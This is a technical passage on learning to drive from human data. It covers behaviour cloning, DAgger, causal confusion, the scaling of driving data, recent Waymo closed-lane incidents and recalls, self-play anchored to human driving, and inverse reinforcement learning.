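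Errors stay limited if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over the possible situations, as they were with Pomerleau's shifted images. Another remedy is action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. In the simulation, chunks of four or eight actions reduced the growth of errors. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies these two remedies because it interprets the proof as showing that no change to the learning method alone can prevent exponential growth. However, a car that decides ten times a second would go 0.8 seconds without reacting to anything new if it used chunks of eight actions.

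How much of this applies to driving is unclear. Simchowitz and colleagues designed their system to be difficult, and when Foster and colleagues used cloning to train a simulated walking robot, whose actions are also continuous, errors did not grow with the length of the run. But both results suggest that how fast errors grow depends on the task and the form of the policy, and that no single formula can give the rate for cars.

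### Asking the driver to correct the learner

The most direct remedy is to find out what the human would do in the situations the policy gets itself into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works like this:

1. Train a policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of them.
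4. Add the answers to the recordings, train again on everything and repeat.

If the policy drifts half a metre to the right, the next round of training includes the correct response to that position. The extra error then grows in proportion to the length of the drive rather than to its square, as long as the expert could recover quickly from the policy's mistakes. The number of rounds the proof requires also grows with the length of the drive.

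Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing video game, where mistakes are harmless. On a real road, someone would have to sit in the car while it made mistakes. The expert would also have to judge the right steering angle without the car responding to their steering. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) point out in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that some situations are too dangerous to set up at all.

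In a simulator, the expert can be another program, which can supply as many example actions as training needs. PlanT, for instance, imitated a program with handwritten rules. But somebody has to write that program, so copying no longer saves the work of writing driving rules by hand.

### Disturbing the recordings instead

Waymo's researchers wanted a method that did not put drivers in new situations. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, started with 30 million examples from about 60 days of human driving. Their network received a map of the road, the traffic lights and the surrounding vehicles, so it did not have to interpret camera images. Pure imitation still failed. For example, the simulated car got stuck or hit a parked vehicle on a narrow street when it could have edged past.

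They made two changes. The first updates Pomerleau's idea. They took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path through the new point and back to the original end. The second half of the path shows the network how to recover. They gave each altered example a tenth of the weight of a real one, so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve.

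The second change was to the loss. The recordings contained no collisions, so they did not directly show why drivers keep away from other vehicles. Bansal and colleagues therefore added penalties for bad outcomes, including one for any overlap between the car's predicted position and another object. They kept disturbed paths that led to a collision or off the road so that the training data would include cases where the new penalties applied.

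The resulting network handled turns, stop signs and traffic lights on a real car. But the penalties for collisions and leaving the road are the kind of terms used in a handwritten reward, and the designers again had to decide how much each should count. They also expected that highly interactive situations, such as merging, might still need reinforcement learning.

### The brake light on the dashboard

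Some failures of imitation happen because the network learns to respond to the wrong cue. De Haan and colleagues describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One network learns from images that include the dashboard, and another from the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the human's braking well. On the road, the network trained without the dashboard brakes for pedestrians, but the other brakes only when the light is on, and the light doesn't come on until the car brakes.

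This is causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the human's action but does not cause it. An ordinary test on unseen recordings cannot reveal it, because the light and the braking occur together there too.

A car's own recent movement can mislead a policy in the same way. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and then moves off. If the driver's actions are recorded every tenth of a second, a policy that repeats the previous action is right on 299 steps out of 300. It is wrong only on the step when the driver moves off, so a car following it would never leave the light. Bansal and colleagues describe a similar shortcut, in which a network stops at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. To prevent this, they removed the car's past positions from half of the training examples.

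De Haan and colleagues reprint another team's results from a driving simulation in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two networks with the same design differed only in whether they received the car's past path:

| | With past path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

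The extra information improved the predictions but made the driving worse. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so the distances and interventions are better evidence.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network that can work with any selection of its inputs, let it drive with different selections, and keep the selection that does best. Comparing them requires either a score for each drive, which again means writing a reward, or an expert's answers, though far fewer than DAgger needs.

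More recordings of the same kind may not help. Pomerleau trained one network on a dirt road with a ditch on its right. The network drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side when going the other way, because it had learned to steer by the ditch, which was now on the left. More training in the first direction would only have strengthened its reliance on the ditch. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls this kind of problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning", and notes that each case has so far needed either its own fix or the expense of asking an expert.

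### Predicting a driver and driving well

On nuPlan, UrbanDriver predicted human driving better than a simple rule-based program but drove worse, and growing errors and misleading shortcuts may help explain why. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found the same tendency across a wider range of programs. The scores run from 0 to 100, and the closed-loop scores are from tests in which traffic reacts to the car.

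| Program | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open, a network that copies humans | 86 | 54 |
| Urban Driver, a network that copies humans | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN, a network that copies humans | 64 | 72 |
| IDM, a simple rule for following the car ahead | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, which tries 15 variations of that rule | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, PDM-Closed with a learned addition | 84 | 92 |

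PDM-Open predicted human driving best, although it received no information about other road users. Its only inputs were the middle of the lane along its route and the car's recent movement. In one example, it chose the same lane as the human, but its small errors grew until it left the road. IDM chose a different lane, which gave it a very poor open-loop score, but it stayed safely on the road.

Causal confusion may play a part too. Dauner and colleagues tested a version of PDM-Open that did not receive the lane information. Adding the car's past movement to its inputs raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered its closed-loop score from 51 to 38. PlanCNN, the best closed-loop driver among the copying networks, does not receive the car's own speed or movement, which the researchers think may explain its result.

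The conflict also depends on how nuPlan defines the scores. The open-loop score covers the next eight seconds, but the simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan. PDM-Hybrid exploits this difference by leaving the first two seconds to PDM-Closed and using a network to adjust the rest, which doubles the open-loop score without changing how the car drives. The table therefore shows that open-loop scores are a poor way to choose between designs, but not that better prediction always makes a given design drive worse.

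### How far more data goes

Waymo has since tested whether better prediction makes the same design drive better. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained networks of increasing size on up to 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, about 300 times as much as ChauffeurNet had. As the computing power used for training grew, prediction improved steadily, and so did closed-loop driving in 30-second simulations. Failures fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of computing power removed a similar fraction of the failures that more computing could remove. The fitted curve also includes a constant number of failures that no amount of training compute would remove.

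Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a conflict because they compared programs that differed in many ways at once. This explanation is partly convincing, but their measure of failure favours imitation. A simulated drive failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Running a red light would count only if it led to one of these outcomes. The car's driving also depended on more than the network's predictions. At each step, the program drew 128 possible plans and picked one close to the others, with a bonus for progress. The researchers tuned the weight of that bonus separately for each network.

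Adding recordings may help less if the network isn't also enlarged. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), cloned policies drove better in closed-loop simulation as the training data grew, but their performance approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes.

Simulation can add recoveries that ordinary recordings lack. In *SimScale*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) took 100,000 recorded scenes and moved the car off the human's path by up to 2 metres sideways and 20 metres along the road. They then generated the camera images from the new position and a path for the car to follow. The table shows scores out of 100 on a newer version of NAVSIM for networks trained on real scenes alone and for networks trained on both real and simulated scenes.

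| Program | Difficult scenes | Ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| LTF | 24.4 → 30.2 | 81.5 → 84.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | 27.5 → 32.6 | 84.2 → 85.9 |
| GTRS-Dense, smaller | 38.3 → 46.9 | 82.3 → 84.6 |
| GTRS-Dense, larger | 41.9 → 48.0 | 84.0 → 84.6 |
| PDM-Closed, with exact information | 51.3 | |
| Human drivers | | 90.3 |

Every network improved without any new data from real driving. On ordinary scenes, the simulated data closed between a tenth and a third of the gap to the human score. On difficult scenes, even the best network still scored below the handwritten rules of PDM-Closed, although PDM-Closed had exact information about the traffic. Each test covers only a few seconds of driving, so the results provide little evidence about errors that build up over a minute.

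Tian and colleagues compared two sources of recovery demonstrations, recorded human paths that led back towards the original route and new paths from PDM-Closed. The human paths helped less and stopped helping sooner, probably because they always returned the car to the same place. PDM-Closed found a wider range of solutions, but it chooses its paths with a handwritten score. The researchers also discarded bad examples using a score with separate parts for collisions, traffic lights, lane keeping, comfort and other factors.

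The larger GTRS-Dense network performed almost the same when the researchers left out the demonstrated paths in the simulated scenes and trained on the score alone (48.0 instead of 47.7). When they did this with the real scenes, without any simulated ones, the network's performance fell from 41.9 to 38.8. The human examples were still useful in the real scenes, but away from the human's path the network could learn just as much from a hand-written formula.

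## Situations that good drivers' records do not cover

A policy that copied human driving perfectly could still drive badly. The recordings may not include the situation the car is in, or they may show good drivers doing something the car should not copy.

### How many examples of a rare event?

Suppose a car meets a certain event, such as a patrol car weaving across a motorway to slow the traffic behind it, once in 3 million km. If the recorded drivers average 40 km/h, collections of three different sizes would contain this many examples:

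| Recordings | Distance | Expected examples |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 0.000007 |
| 52 days, the size of a large public Waymo dataset | 50,000 km | 0.02 |
| 447,000 hours, the most that Baniodeh and colleagues used | 18 million km | 6 |

The 52 days of driving have about a 1 in 60 chance of containing the event. The largest collection has six examples, but they hardly affect training because behaviour cloning minimises the average error over all recorded moments. If each event lasts ten seconds and the recordings contain ten moments per second, the six events make up 600 of the 16 billion moments. A policy that gets all 600 wrong has almost the same average error as one that gets them right.

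Engineers can give the rare moments more weight, but they have to find them first, which means knowing what to search for.

A person who drives 20,000 km a year would encounter this event once in 150 years and would probably handle it, because people know what the police are for and can guess why a patrol car is weaving. A policy that only copies recorded driving has to learn this from the recordings.

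Each such event is rare, but there are many kinds. If there were 1,000 kinds, each as rare as this one, a car would meet one of them every 3,000 km. Waymo has said that its fleet drives over 4 million miles (6.4 million km) a week, so the fleet would meet about 2,000 such events a week.

### What the best drivers leave out

Copying only the best drivers makes examples of how to get out of trouble even scarcer, because good drivers avoid trouble early. Suppose an ordinary driver has to brake hard or swerve once in 5,000 km, and a very good driver once in 50,000 km. A million kilometres of ordinary driving would then contain 200 emergencies, while the same distance of very good driving would contain only 20.

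Good drivers' records omit some situations entirely because good drivers avoid them. A good driver who sees that a motorway ramp is closed takes another road, so the recording shows a car passing a ramp, as thousands of others do. It doesn't show how to leave a closed ramp after entering it by mistake.

Recordings of ordinary drivers contain more emergencies than those of good drivers, but also more bad reactions to them, so adding these recordings is not a simple remedy. Simulation can provide examples of recoveries missing from good drivers' records without anyone having to drive badly, but somebody has to think of each event and build it into the simulator, including how the people in it behave.

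### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless taxis entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near San Francisco. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that another taxi tried the next day to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

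On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped its driverless freeway rides in every city that had them.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in July with the US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes 13 earlier cases. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. On a single day in May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo had already tried to fix the problem by updating the software in June, and had resumed freeway driving.

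The updated cars then entered closed lanes in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and in three more on 9 November, according to a new recall filing described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). That recall covered 4,488 vehicles and had no permanent fix at the end of November. Waymo issued a second recall for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and had fixed this problem before it filed the notice.

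At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 23 million miles (37 million km) over those 40 days, so the 11 incidents come to roughly one per 3 million km. The rate per kilometre of freeway must have been higher, because most of the fleet's driving is probably on other roads. The figure also counts only mistakes. Roadworks are common, and the cars may have handled most of them correctly. The recordings may lack the particular arrangement of cones, signs and traffic that led to a mistake.

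The cause could also lie elsewhere. In its July filing with NHTSA, Waymo says its cars gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. Failing to recognise the zone is a fault in perception, but if a car recognises it and still gives too much weight to another hazard, the problem is in its objective, which determines how it weighs one danger against another. The software update addressed both possibilities.

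Even a fault in the priorities could come from a handwritten rule, a reward term or something the software learned from human driving. Public accounts of the November incidents show that a car can fail in unusual situations even after a great deal of driving, but they do not identify the source of the failures or show that gaps in the training recordings caused them.

Two other Waymo recalls involved unusual situations. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), it reported that cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. In the school-bus report, Waymo also mentions features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, so one rule may have interfered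 with another. More recordings of good driving would not necessarily fix that problem.

### The same company's crash record

By Waymo's own analysis, its cars have nevertheless had far fewer crashes than human drivers would have. Over 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026, they had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 the company estimates for human drivers on comparable roads. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

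TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study that also found a lower crash rate for Waymo. Over about 50 million miles, the rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

This record is consistent with the events of November. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, and its figures stop in June. More importantly, the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of injury crashes would not include them. A crash rate is a poor measure of whether a car obeys a rule when breaking it happens to do no harm.

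### Good drivers break rules too

Unlike freeway closures, stop signs appear in the recordings constantly. But many careful drivers slow to walking pace, see that nobody is coming and roll through, even though the law requires a full stop.

Suppose 80% of the recorded drivers cross the line at 8 km/h and 20% stop completely. What a policy learns from them depends on how training measures its error:

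- If training minimises the squared error in speed, the best single prediction is the average, 6.4 km/h. The car never stops, even though a fifth of the drivers did.
- If training teaches the policy the probability of each action, and the car picks actions in those proportions, it stops 20% of the time.
- If the car always takes the most probable action, it never stops.

All three copies are accurate in their own way, and more recordings of the same drivers would only make the proportions more exact.

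An engineer could keep only the recordings with a full stop, but drivers often stop fully because another car is coming. Most of the remaining examples might then include cross traffic, and the policy could learn to stop for traffic instead of for the sign. The Tartu cars, which had no reward term for stop signs, drove in much the same way. Filtering also requires engineers to define a full stop, and to define compliance with every other rule that drivers bend, which is work that copying was supposed to avoid.

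The engineer also would not want to remove every violation from the recordings. Crossing a solid line to get around a stopped van is often sensible, but rolling through a stop sign is illegal even when it is safe. The recordings have no labels showing which violations a driverless car may copy.

In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars with a test version of its Full Self-Driving software. A feature let them roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles an hour (9 km/h) if they detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla had built this in deliberately, so the cars had not learned it by copying people. The company turned the feature off with a software update. The case shows that US regulators may reject in software what they seldom punish in a person, even when the software checks that the junction is clear.

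In October 2025, NHTSA opened a wider investigation into Full Self-Driving after reports that cars using it had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes. Good drivers rarely do either, so the reports are weak evidence about the effects of copying them.

### Copying first, then learning from a reward

The usual solution to both problems is to combine imitation with reinforcement learning. The policy learns normal driving from human recordings and learns what happens after a mistake by practicing in a simulator.

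In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Waymo researchers trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving, combining an imitation loss with a simple reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They then sorted the test scenes by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in easy scenes, which were common in the recordings. In the most difficult scenes, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone.

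The reward helped most where human examples were scarce, as one would expect if rarity is the problem. But it covered only two kinds of failure, and measuring collisions and road edges cannot show whether a car obeys traffic rules.

Many newer systems first copy human driving and then adjust the policy with a reward. The NAVSIM models that Zhu and colleagues studied were trained this way, and some gained points during the second stage but kept to their lanes less well. Other newer systems start with reinforcement learning and use human driving only to keep the policy from learning strange behavior.

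### Half an hour of human driving

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (June 2026) measures how much human driving the second approach needs. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues took short scenes from a public Waymo dataset. In each scene, a car had to reach the recorded road user's final position, which that road user had reached within nine seconds. The only rewards were 1 point for reaching this goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road.

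They first trained a network by behaviour cloning on a small amount of driving by Waymo's expert drivers. They left out the other drivers in the scenes because the recordings of them were noisier and nobody could vouch for how well they drove. Then they froze this network, called the anchor, and trained a new policy from scratch by self-play. The loss for the new policy was

reinforcement-learning loss + λ × D

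where D measures how far the policy's choices are from the anchor's, and λ is a weight, set to 0.075. For a given situation,

D = Σ h(a) × ln(h(a) / π(a))

Here h(a) is the probability that the anchor gives to action a, π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to it, and the sum runs over all actions. Suppose the anchor slows down 90% of the time and keeps its speed 10% of the time. D is 0 if the policy does the same, 0.37 if the policy is equally likely to do either, and 1.76 if it slows down only 10% of the time.

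The comparison takes place in situations that the policy itself gets into, unlike in ordinary cloning. The policy practised for the equivalent of 63 years in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

The researchers tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users repeated their recorded movements. A collision counts as the car's fault if the car drove into something in front of it. The last row shows results for SMART, a network that learned by imitation.

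| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| 52 days (SMART) | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Training a car with half an hour of human driving data cut its at-fault collisions from 213 to 62. The remaining collisions were also milder. The impact changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles an hour in only about one of the 62, compared with about 50 of the 213.

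With human data, the car also drove less hurriedly. Its average drive lasted 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.8 seconds without human data, and it left larger gaps and gave way more often at junctions. Drives without human data were shorter because discounting makes an early arrival worth more.

However, cars trained with human data left the road about twice as often, and training with ten minutes of that data raised the total number of collisions. SMART's low completion rate cannot be fairly compared with that of the self-play cars, because they were given the location of their goal and a traffic-prediction network like SMART normally is not.

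### Where more human driving did not help

Increasing the human data from 30 minutes to 30 hours hardly changed the rate of at-fault collisions, and the differences are within the variation between training runs. Total collisions fell slightly. A separate score for how closely the cars' movements resembled recorded traffic rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of human data, then stayed there as the data increased. SMART scored 0.755.

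Training the anchor on more data made it a better driver to imitate, but did not make the final policy more humanlike, at least by this measure. Driving alone, the anchor completed 37% of the scenes without a failure after training on 30 minutes of data and 67% after training on 30 hours. This casts doubt on the researchers' suggestion that the anchor's quality limits the score. The fixed weight λ may matter more, since it determines how closely the policy has to follow the anchor.

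The variety of scenes made a much larger difference. With the same 30 minutes of human driving, at-fault collisions fell from 14% to 0.7% when the number of training scenes rose from 10 to 50,000. Each scene came from real traffic and supplied a map, starting positions and goals. The 30 minutes covers only the driving that the anchor copied, while the 50,000 scenes would last 125 hours if played back. The method still needs a large collection of real situations, though recording where vehicles started and finished is easier than recording good driving.

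The researchers also picked the 200 test scenes in which the recorded car's path crossed the most other paths. The best policies with at least 30 minutes of human data caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of these scenes, compared with 4.9% for self-play alone. SMART, which uses pure imitation, caused collisions in 2.7%, so those policies no longer had an advantage over it in at-fault collisions.

Half an hour of human driving covers about 20 km, which is too little to teach a car about rare events. The policy seems to learn from it which of many workable ways of driving people use, such as how much room to leave and when to give way. Emergencies come up in self-play, where the cars drive almost at random early in training, so each policy encounters far more near misses than a human driver would in a lifetime.

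But self-play produces only the kinds of trouble that the simulator contains. Simulated vehicles can cut in or stop suddenly, but nobody closes a lane with cones or holds back traffic for the police. The method therefore covers rare events in which ordinary vehicles move in unusual ways, but not those in which a driver must know what something means, such as a row of cones.

### SPACeR: a larger human model

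Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, used human data in a similar way but took much more of it. Their anchor is CAT-K, a version of SMART trained on the entire Waymo dataset. It affects training twice. A penalty keeps the policy's probabilities close to the anchor's, and a reward term adds

w × ln(probability that the anchor gives to the chosen action)

at every step, where w is a weight. A car that does something the anchor considers unlikely loses points immediately, so it doesn't have to wait for a collision to learn that the action was odd.

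The researchers compared several programs on the same kind of realism score:

| Program | Realism | Distance from the human path |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 0.710 | 12.7 m |
| Self-play with an earlier form of human penalty | 0.716 | 12.3 m |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 4.1 m |
| SMART | 0.720 | 1.8 m |
| CAT-K | 0.766 | 1.5 m |

SPACeR was more realistic than the other self-play programs but less realistic than its own anchor. It is smaller than CAT-K, with about 65,000 adjustable numbers, and runs roughly ten times as fast. This is an advantage because the researchers built it mainly to simulate traffic for testing other cars.

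The second row conflicts with the result from 2026. That earlier form of penalty apparently used a small amount of human driving, and it made almost no difference here. The amount of practice may explain the conflict, since the SPACeR experiments ran for 1 billion steps and the 2026 study ran for 20 billion. Pedestrians and cyclists in SPACeR's main experiment also followed their recorded paths, so even the "self-play alone" program trained among some human movement. Nobody has run both methods under the same conditions, so it is still unclear when half an hour of human data is enough.

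### The reward still needs designing

Adding human data lets designers write a shorter reward. Cornelisse and colleagues used three terms, far fewer than Gigaflow. When anchored to human data, SPACeR drove just as well without its reward for reaching the goal. But designers still face the same questions about the remaining terms as they would with a longer formula.

The 2026 study gives a parked car 0 points, a safe arrival 1 and a crash −1, so a crash correctly scores worse than staying parked. Most of the older rewards got this order wrong. Without discounting, however, driving still scores higher than staying parked for any car that arrives safely on more than half of its trips, even if it crashes on all the others. The weights that make training work do not reflect how much risk anyone would accept.

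Stop signs are also a problem. The study used a discount factor of 0.99 for each tenth of a second, so a three-second stop delays the goal by 30 steps and lowers its value by 26%. No term rewards stopping, so only the anchor favours it. The policy would also have trouble recognising when to stop, because its inputs describe road users, lanes, lines and road edges, but not traffic lights or signs. The test would not reveal a failure to stop, because a car that ran a stop sign and reached its goal would count as a complete success.

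If the human drivers roll through stop signs, the anchor makes the habit harder to remove. Suppose SPACeR's anchor gives rolling a probability of 80% and stopping 20%. Before weighting, the car receives ln 0.8, or −0.22, for rolling and ln 0.2, or −1.61, for stopping. The formula would penalise stopping more, even though the law requires it, because it is less common. The measure D in the 2026 study is smallest when the policy also rolls 80% of the time, so it would preserve the habit at the same rate.

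A designer who wants full stops therefore has to add a stop-sign term with enough weight to overcome both the incentive to avoid delay and the pull towards human driving. Raising λ makes the car copy people more closely, including their bad habits, while lowering it makes the car follow the reward more closely, even where the reward omits something important. The designer now has fewer weights to choose, but λ sets a single level of reliance on human driving, and the right level differs from rule to rule.

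### Doing what the cars nearby do

People in an unfamiliar situation often look at what everyone else is doing. In *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* (2018), Landolfi and Dragan proposed that driverless cars should do the same. If all the human drivers nearby behave in a certain way, the car probably should too, even if it cannot identify the reason. In their example, a car that has never learned to pull over for an ambulance could still detect that everyone else is pulling over and do the same.

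This might have helped on Interstate 280, where drivers who stayed behind the patrol cars were showing the correct response. It does not require a recording of an earlier traffic break or a rule about one.

The method depends on the nearby drivers being right for separate reasons. Suppose each of five drivers has a 90% chance of responding correctly. If they decide independently, the majority is right about 99% of the time. If four of them follow the first, the group is right only 90% of the time, because the other four add no information. Driverless cars from one company are an extreme case, because they run the same software. When seven of Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes on the same day, each car's behavior would have been a poor guide for the others.

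Following other drivers also fails when there are none, such as when a car reaches a closed ramp on an empty road at night. Other vehicles may also have different permissions, so the car could wrongly follow a lorry into a construction zone that the lorry may be allowed to enter. The car would also copy drivers in breaking rules that people routinely break, such as by rolling through a stop sign where everyone else does.

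A designer could have the car follow other drivers only in situations it does not recognise, and let known rules take priority. The car would then follow them round an unexplained obstacle but still stop at a stop sign. This requires the car to detect that its situation is unfamiliar. It cannot do that if it has failed to recognise the construction zone at all, a possibility that Waymo's July report leaves open.

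## Inferring the objective from people instead of writing it

Systems that combine human driving with a reward still need someone to choose the reward's terms and weights. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates the weights from recorded driving. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem, and *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) turned it into a way of learning to drive. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify a reward for "driving well".

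### Matching the expert's totals

Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just hit another car or is in the middle lane. The expected return of a policy is then

w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + w₃μ₃ + …

where each μ is the average discounted total of one feature over a drive. If two policies have the same totals, they earn the same return whatever the weights are. The program therefore doesn't need to know the expert's weights, as long as it finds a policy with the expert's totals. It works like this:

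1. Start with any policy and calculate its totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Train a new policy with those weights.
4. Repeat until no choice of weights gives the expert more than a tiny lead.

The program then mixes the policies it has found so that their average totals come close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the mixture does almost as well as the expert under the expert's true reward, even if the program never finds that reward. If the features leave out something the expert cares about, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how much the omission matters.

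On a simulated highway, the method learned several driving styles from short demonstrations, including one in which the demonstrator deliberately hit other cars. It reproduces the demonstrator's aims even when they are bad.

### Weights that make the choices likely

Two good drivers may choose differently in the same situation, and one driver may choose differently on different days. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) allowed for this in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by giving every available path a probability. If R(τ) is the reward of a path τ, the driver takes it with probability

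P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Σ exp(R(τ′))

where the sum runs over all the paths the driver could have taken. The best path is the most likely, but a slightly worse one is almost as likely. The name comes from the fact that, of all the probability models that match the driver's average features, this one has the highest entropy, which means that it assumes the least about everything else.

Suppose a driver following another car has three options for the next few seconds. The reward is w₁ × speed + w₂ × gap. The fourth column shows the driver's choices in ten such situations.

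| Option | Speed | Gap | Times chosen | Probability with weights 1 and 0 | Probability with weights 1 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close up | 15 m/s | 8 m | 2 | 72% | 17% |
| Keep the distance | 14 m/s | 20 m | 7 | 27% | 71% |
| Drop back | 11 m/s | 26 m | 1 | 1% | 12% |

With weights of 1 and 0, only speed counts, and the formula wrongly predicts that the driver will usually close up. With weights of 1 and 0.2, keeping the distance earns 14 + 0.2 × 20 = 18, compared with 16.6 for closing up and 16.2 for dropping back. The ten choices are about 500 times as likely under the second pair as under the first.

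The training program finds the best weights by comparing the driver's averages with the predicted ones. The driver's average gap was 18.2 metres, but weights of 1 for speed and 0 for the gap predict 11.4 metres, so the gap needs a higher weight. The program stops when the predicted averages of both features equal the driver's, here at weights of about 1.03 for speed and 0.19 for the gap. These weights imply that the driver would give up 5.4 metres of gap to go one metre per second faster.

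### DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip

In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues at the self-driving company Motional used this formula to drive a real car. Their data was about 556 hours of skilled human driving in Las Vegas, divided into 11-second scenes. They removed scenes with lane changes because they mainly wanted the car to learn how to follow traffic.

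The planner DriveIRL usually generates 50 to 150 candidate paths, which range from hard braking to moderate acceleration. A handwritten safety filter then simulates the car following each path for one second and braking firmly, while the other vehicles brake hard. It rejects any path where the gap to the vehicle ahead would fall below 1.5 metres. A small neural network scores the remaining paths, and the car follows the best one.

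The network does not look at the scene directly. It receives six features that the researchers designed, turns each into a score that can depend on the other five, multiplies each score by a learned weight and adds the results. The reward is therefore still a sum, though how much a feature contributes can change with the situation. Removing features one at a time showed how much the network depended on them. These are some of the results from 1,000 simulated scenes:

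| Feature removed | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.84 |
| Time to collision | 5.5% | 7.0% | 0.79 |
| Speed of and distance to the vehicle ahead | 0.4% | 3.5% | 0.82 |
| The car's own recent path | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.70 |
| Closeness to the speed limit | 0.2% | 2.8% | 0.81 |

Without the time to collision, the same recordings of good drivers produced a much more dangerous car. The recent path helped here, although it misled some of the networks trained by behaviour cloning.

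The safety filter also affected training. The human's exact path is never among the candidates, so the researchers trained the network to prefer the candidate nearest to that path that passed the filter. When they let it learn from candidates that failed the filter, the collision rate rose to 3.6%.

On 3,000 further scenes, DriveIRL's collision rate was 0.1% with the filter and 0.3% without it, compared with 0.5% for a standard car-following formula. Its paths were also about half as far from the human driver's as the formula's were.

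On the Strip, the test rules required the safety driver to handle construction zones, bus stops and giving way to emergency vehicles. Without the filter, the car drove 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route on its own, and the safety driver also took over twice because the car did something undesirable. With the filter, it drove 6.9 of 8.5 miles on its own, and the safety driver took over only when the rules required it. The test shows that a car using a learned score can handle dense traffic and drivers who cut in, but fewer than 16 miles of autonomous driving are far too few to estimate how often it would fail.

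### Learned weights against an expert's

Learning the weights saves the slow work of tuning them by hand, and it may also find better ones. In *Driving with Style* (2019), Rosbach, James and colleagues tested whether it does at Volkswagen, before they developed their network for changing weights during a drive. Their planner compared about 4,000 paths in each planning cycle, using 12 features that people had chosen. An expert first tuned the 12 weights by hand. The researchers then adjusted them with the maximum-entropy method to fit human driving.

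When learning started from the expert's weights, it brought the planner's chosen path 22% closer to the human's on straight roads and 4% closer on curvy ones. The planner's choices also varied less from one cycle to the next. When learning started from random weights, it brought the path 73% closer on straight roads and 43% closer on curvy ones, so the method did not need an expert's guess to improve the planner.

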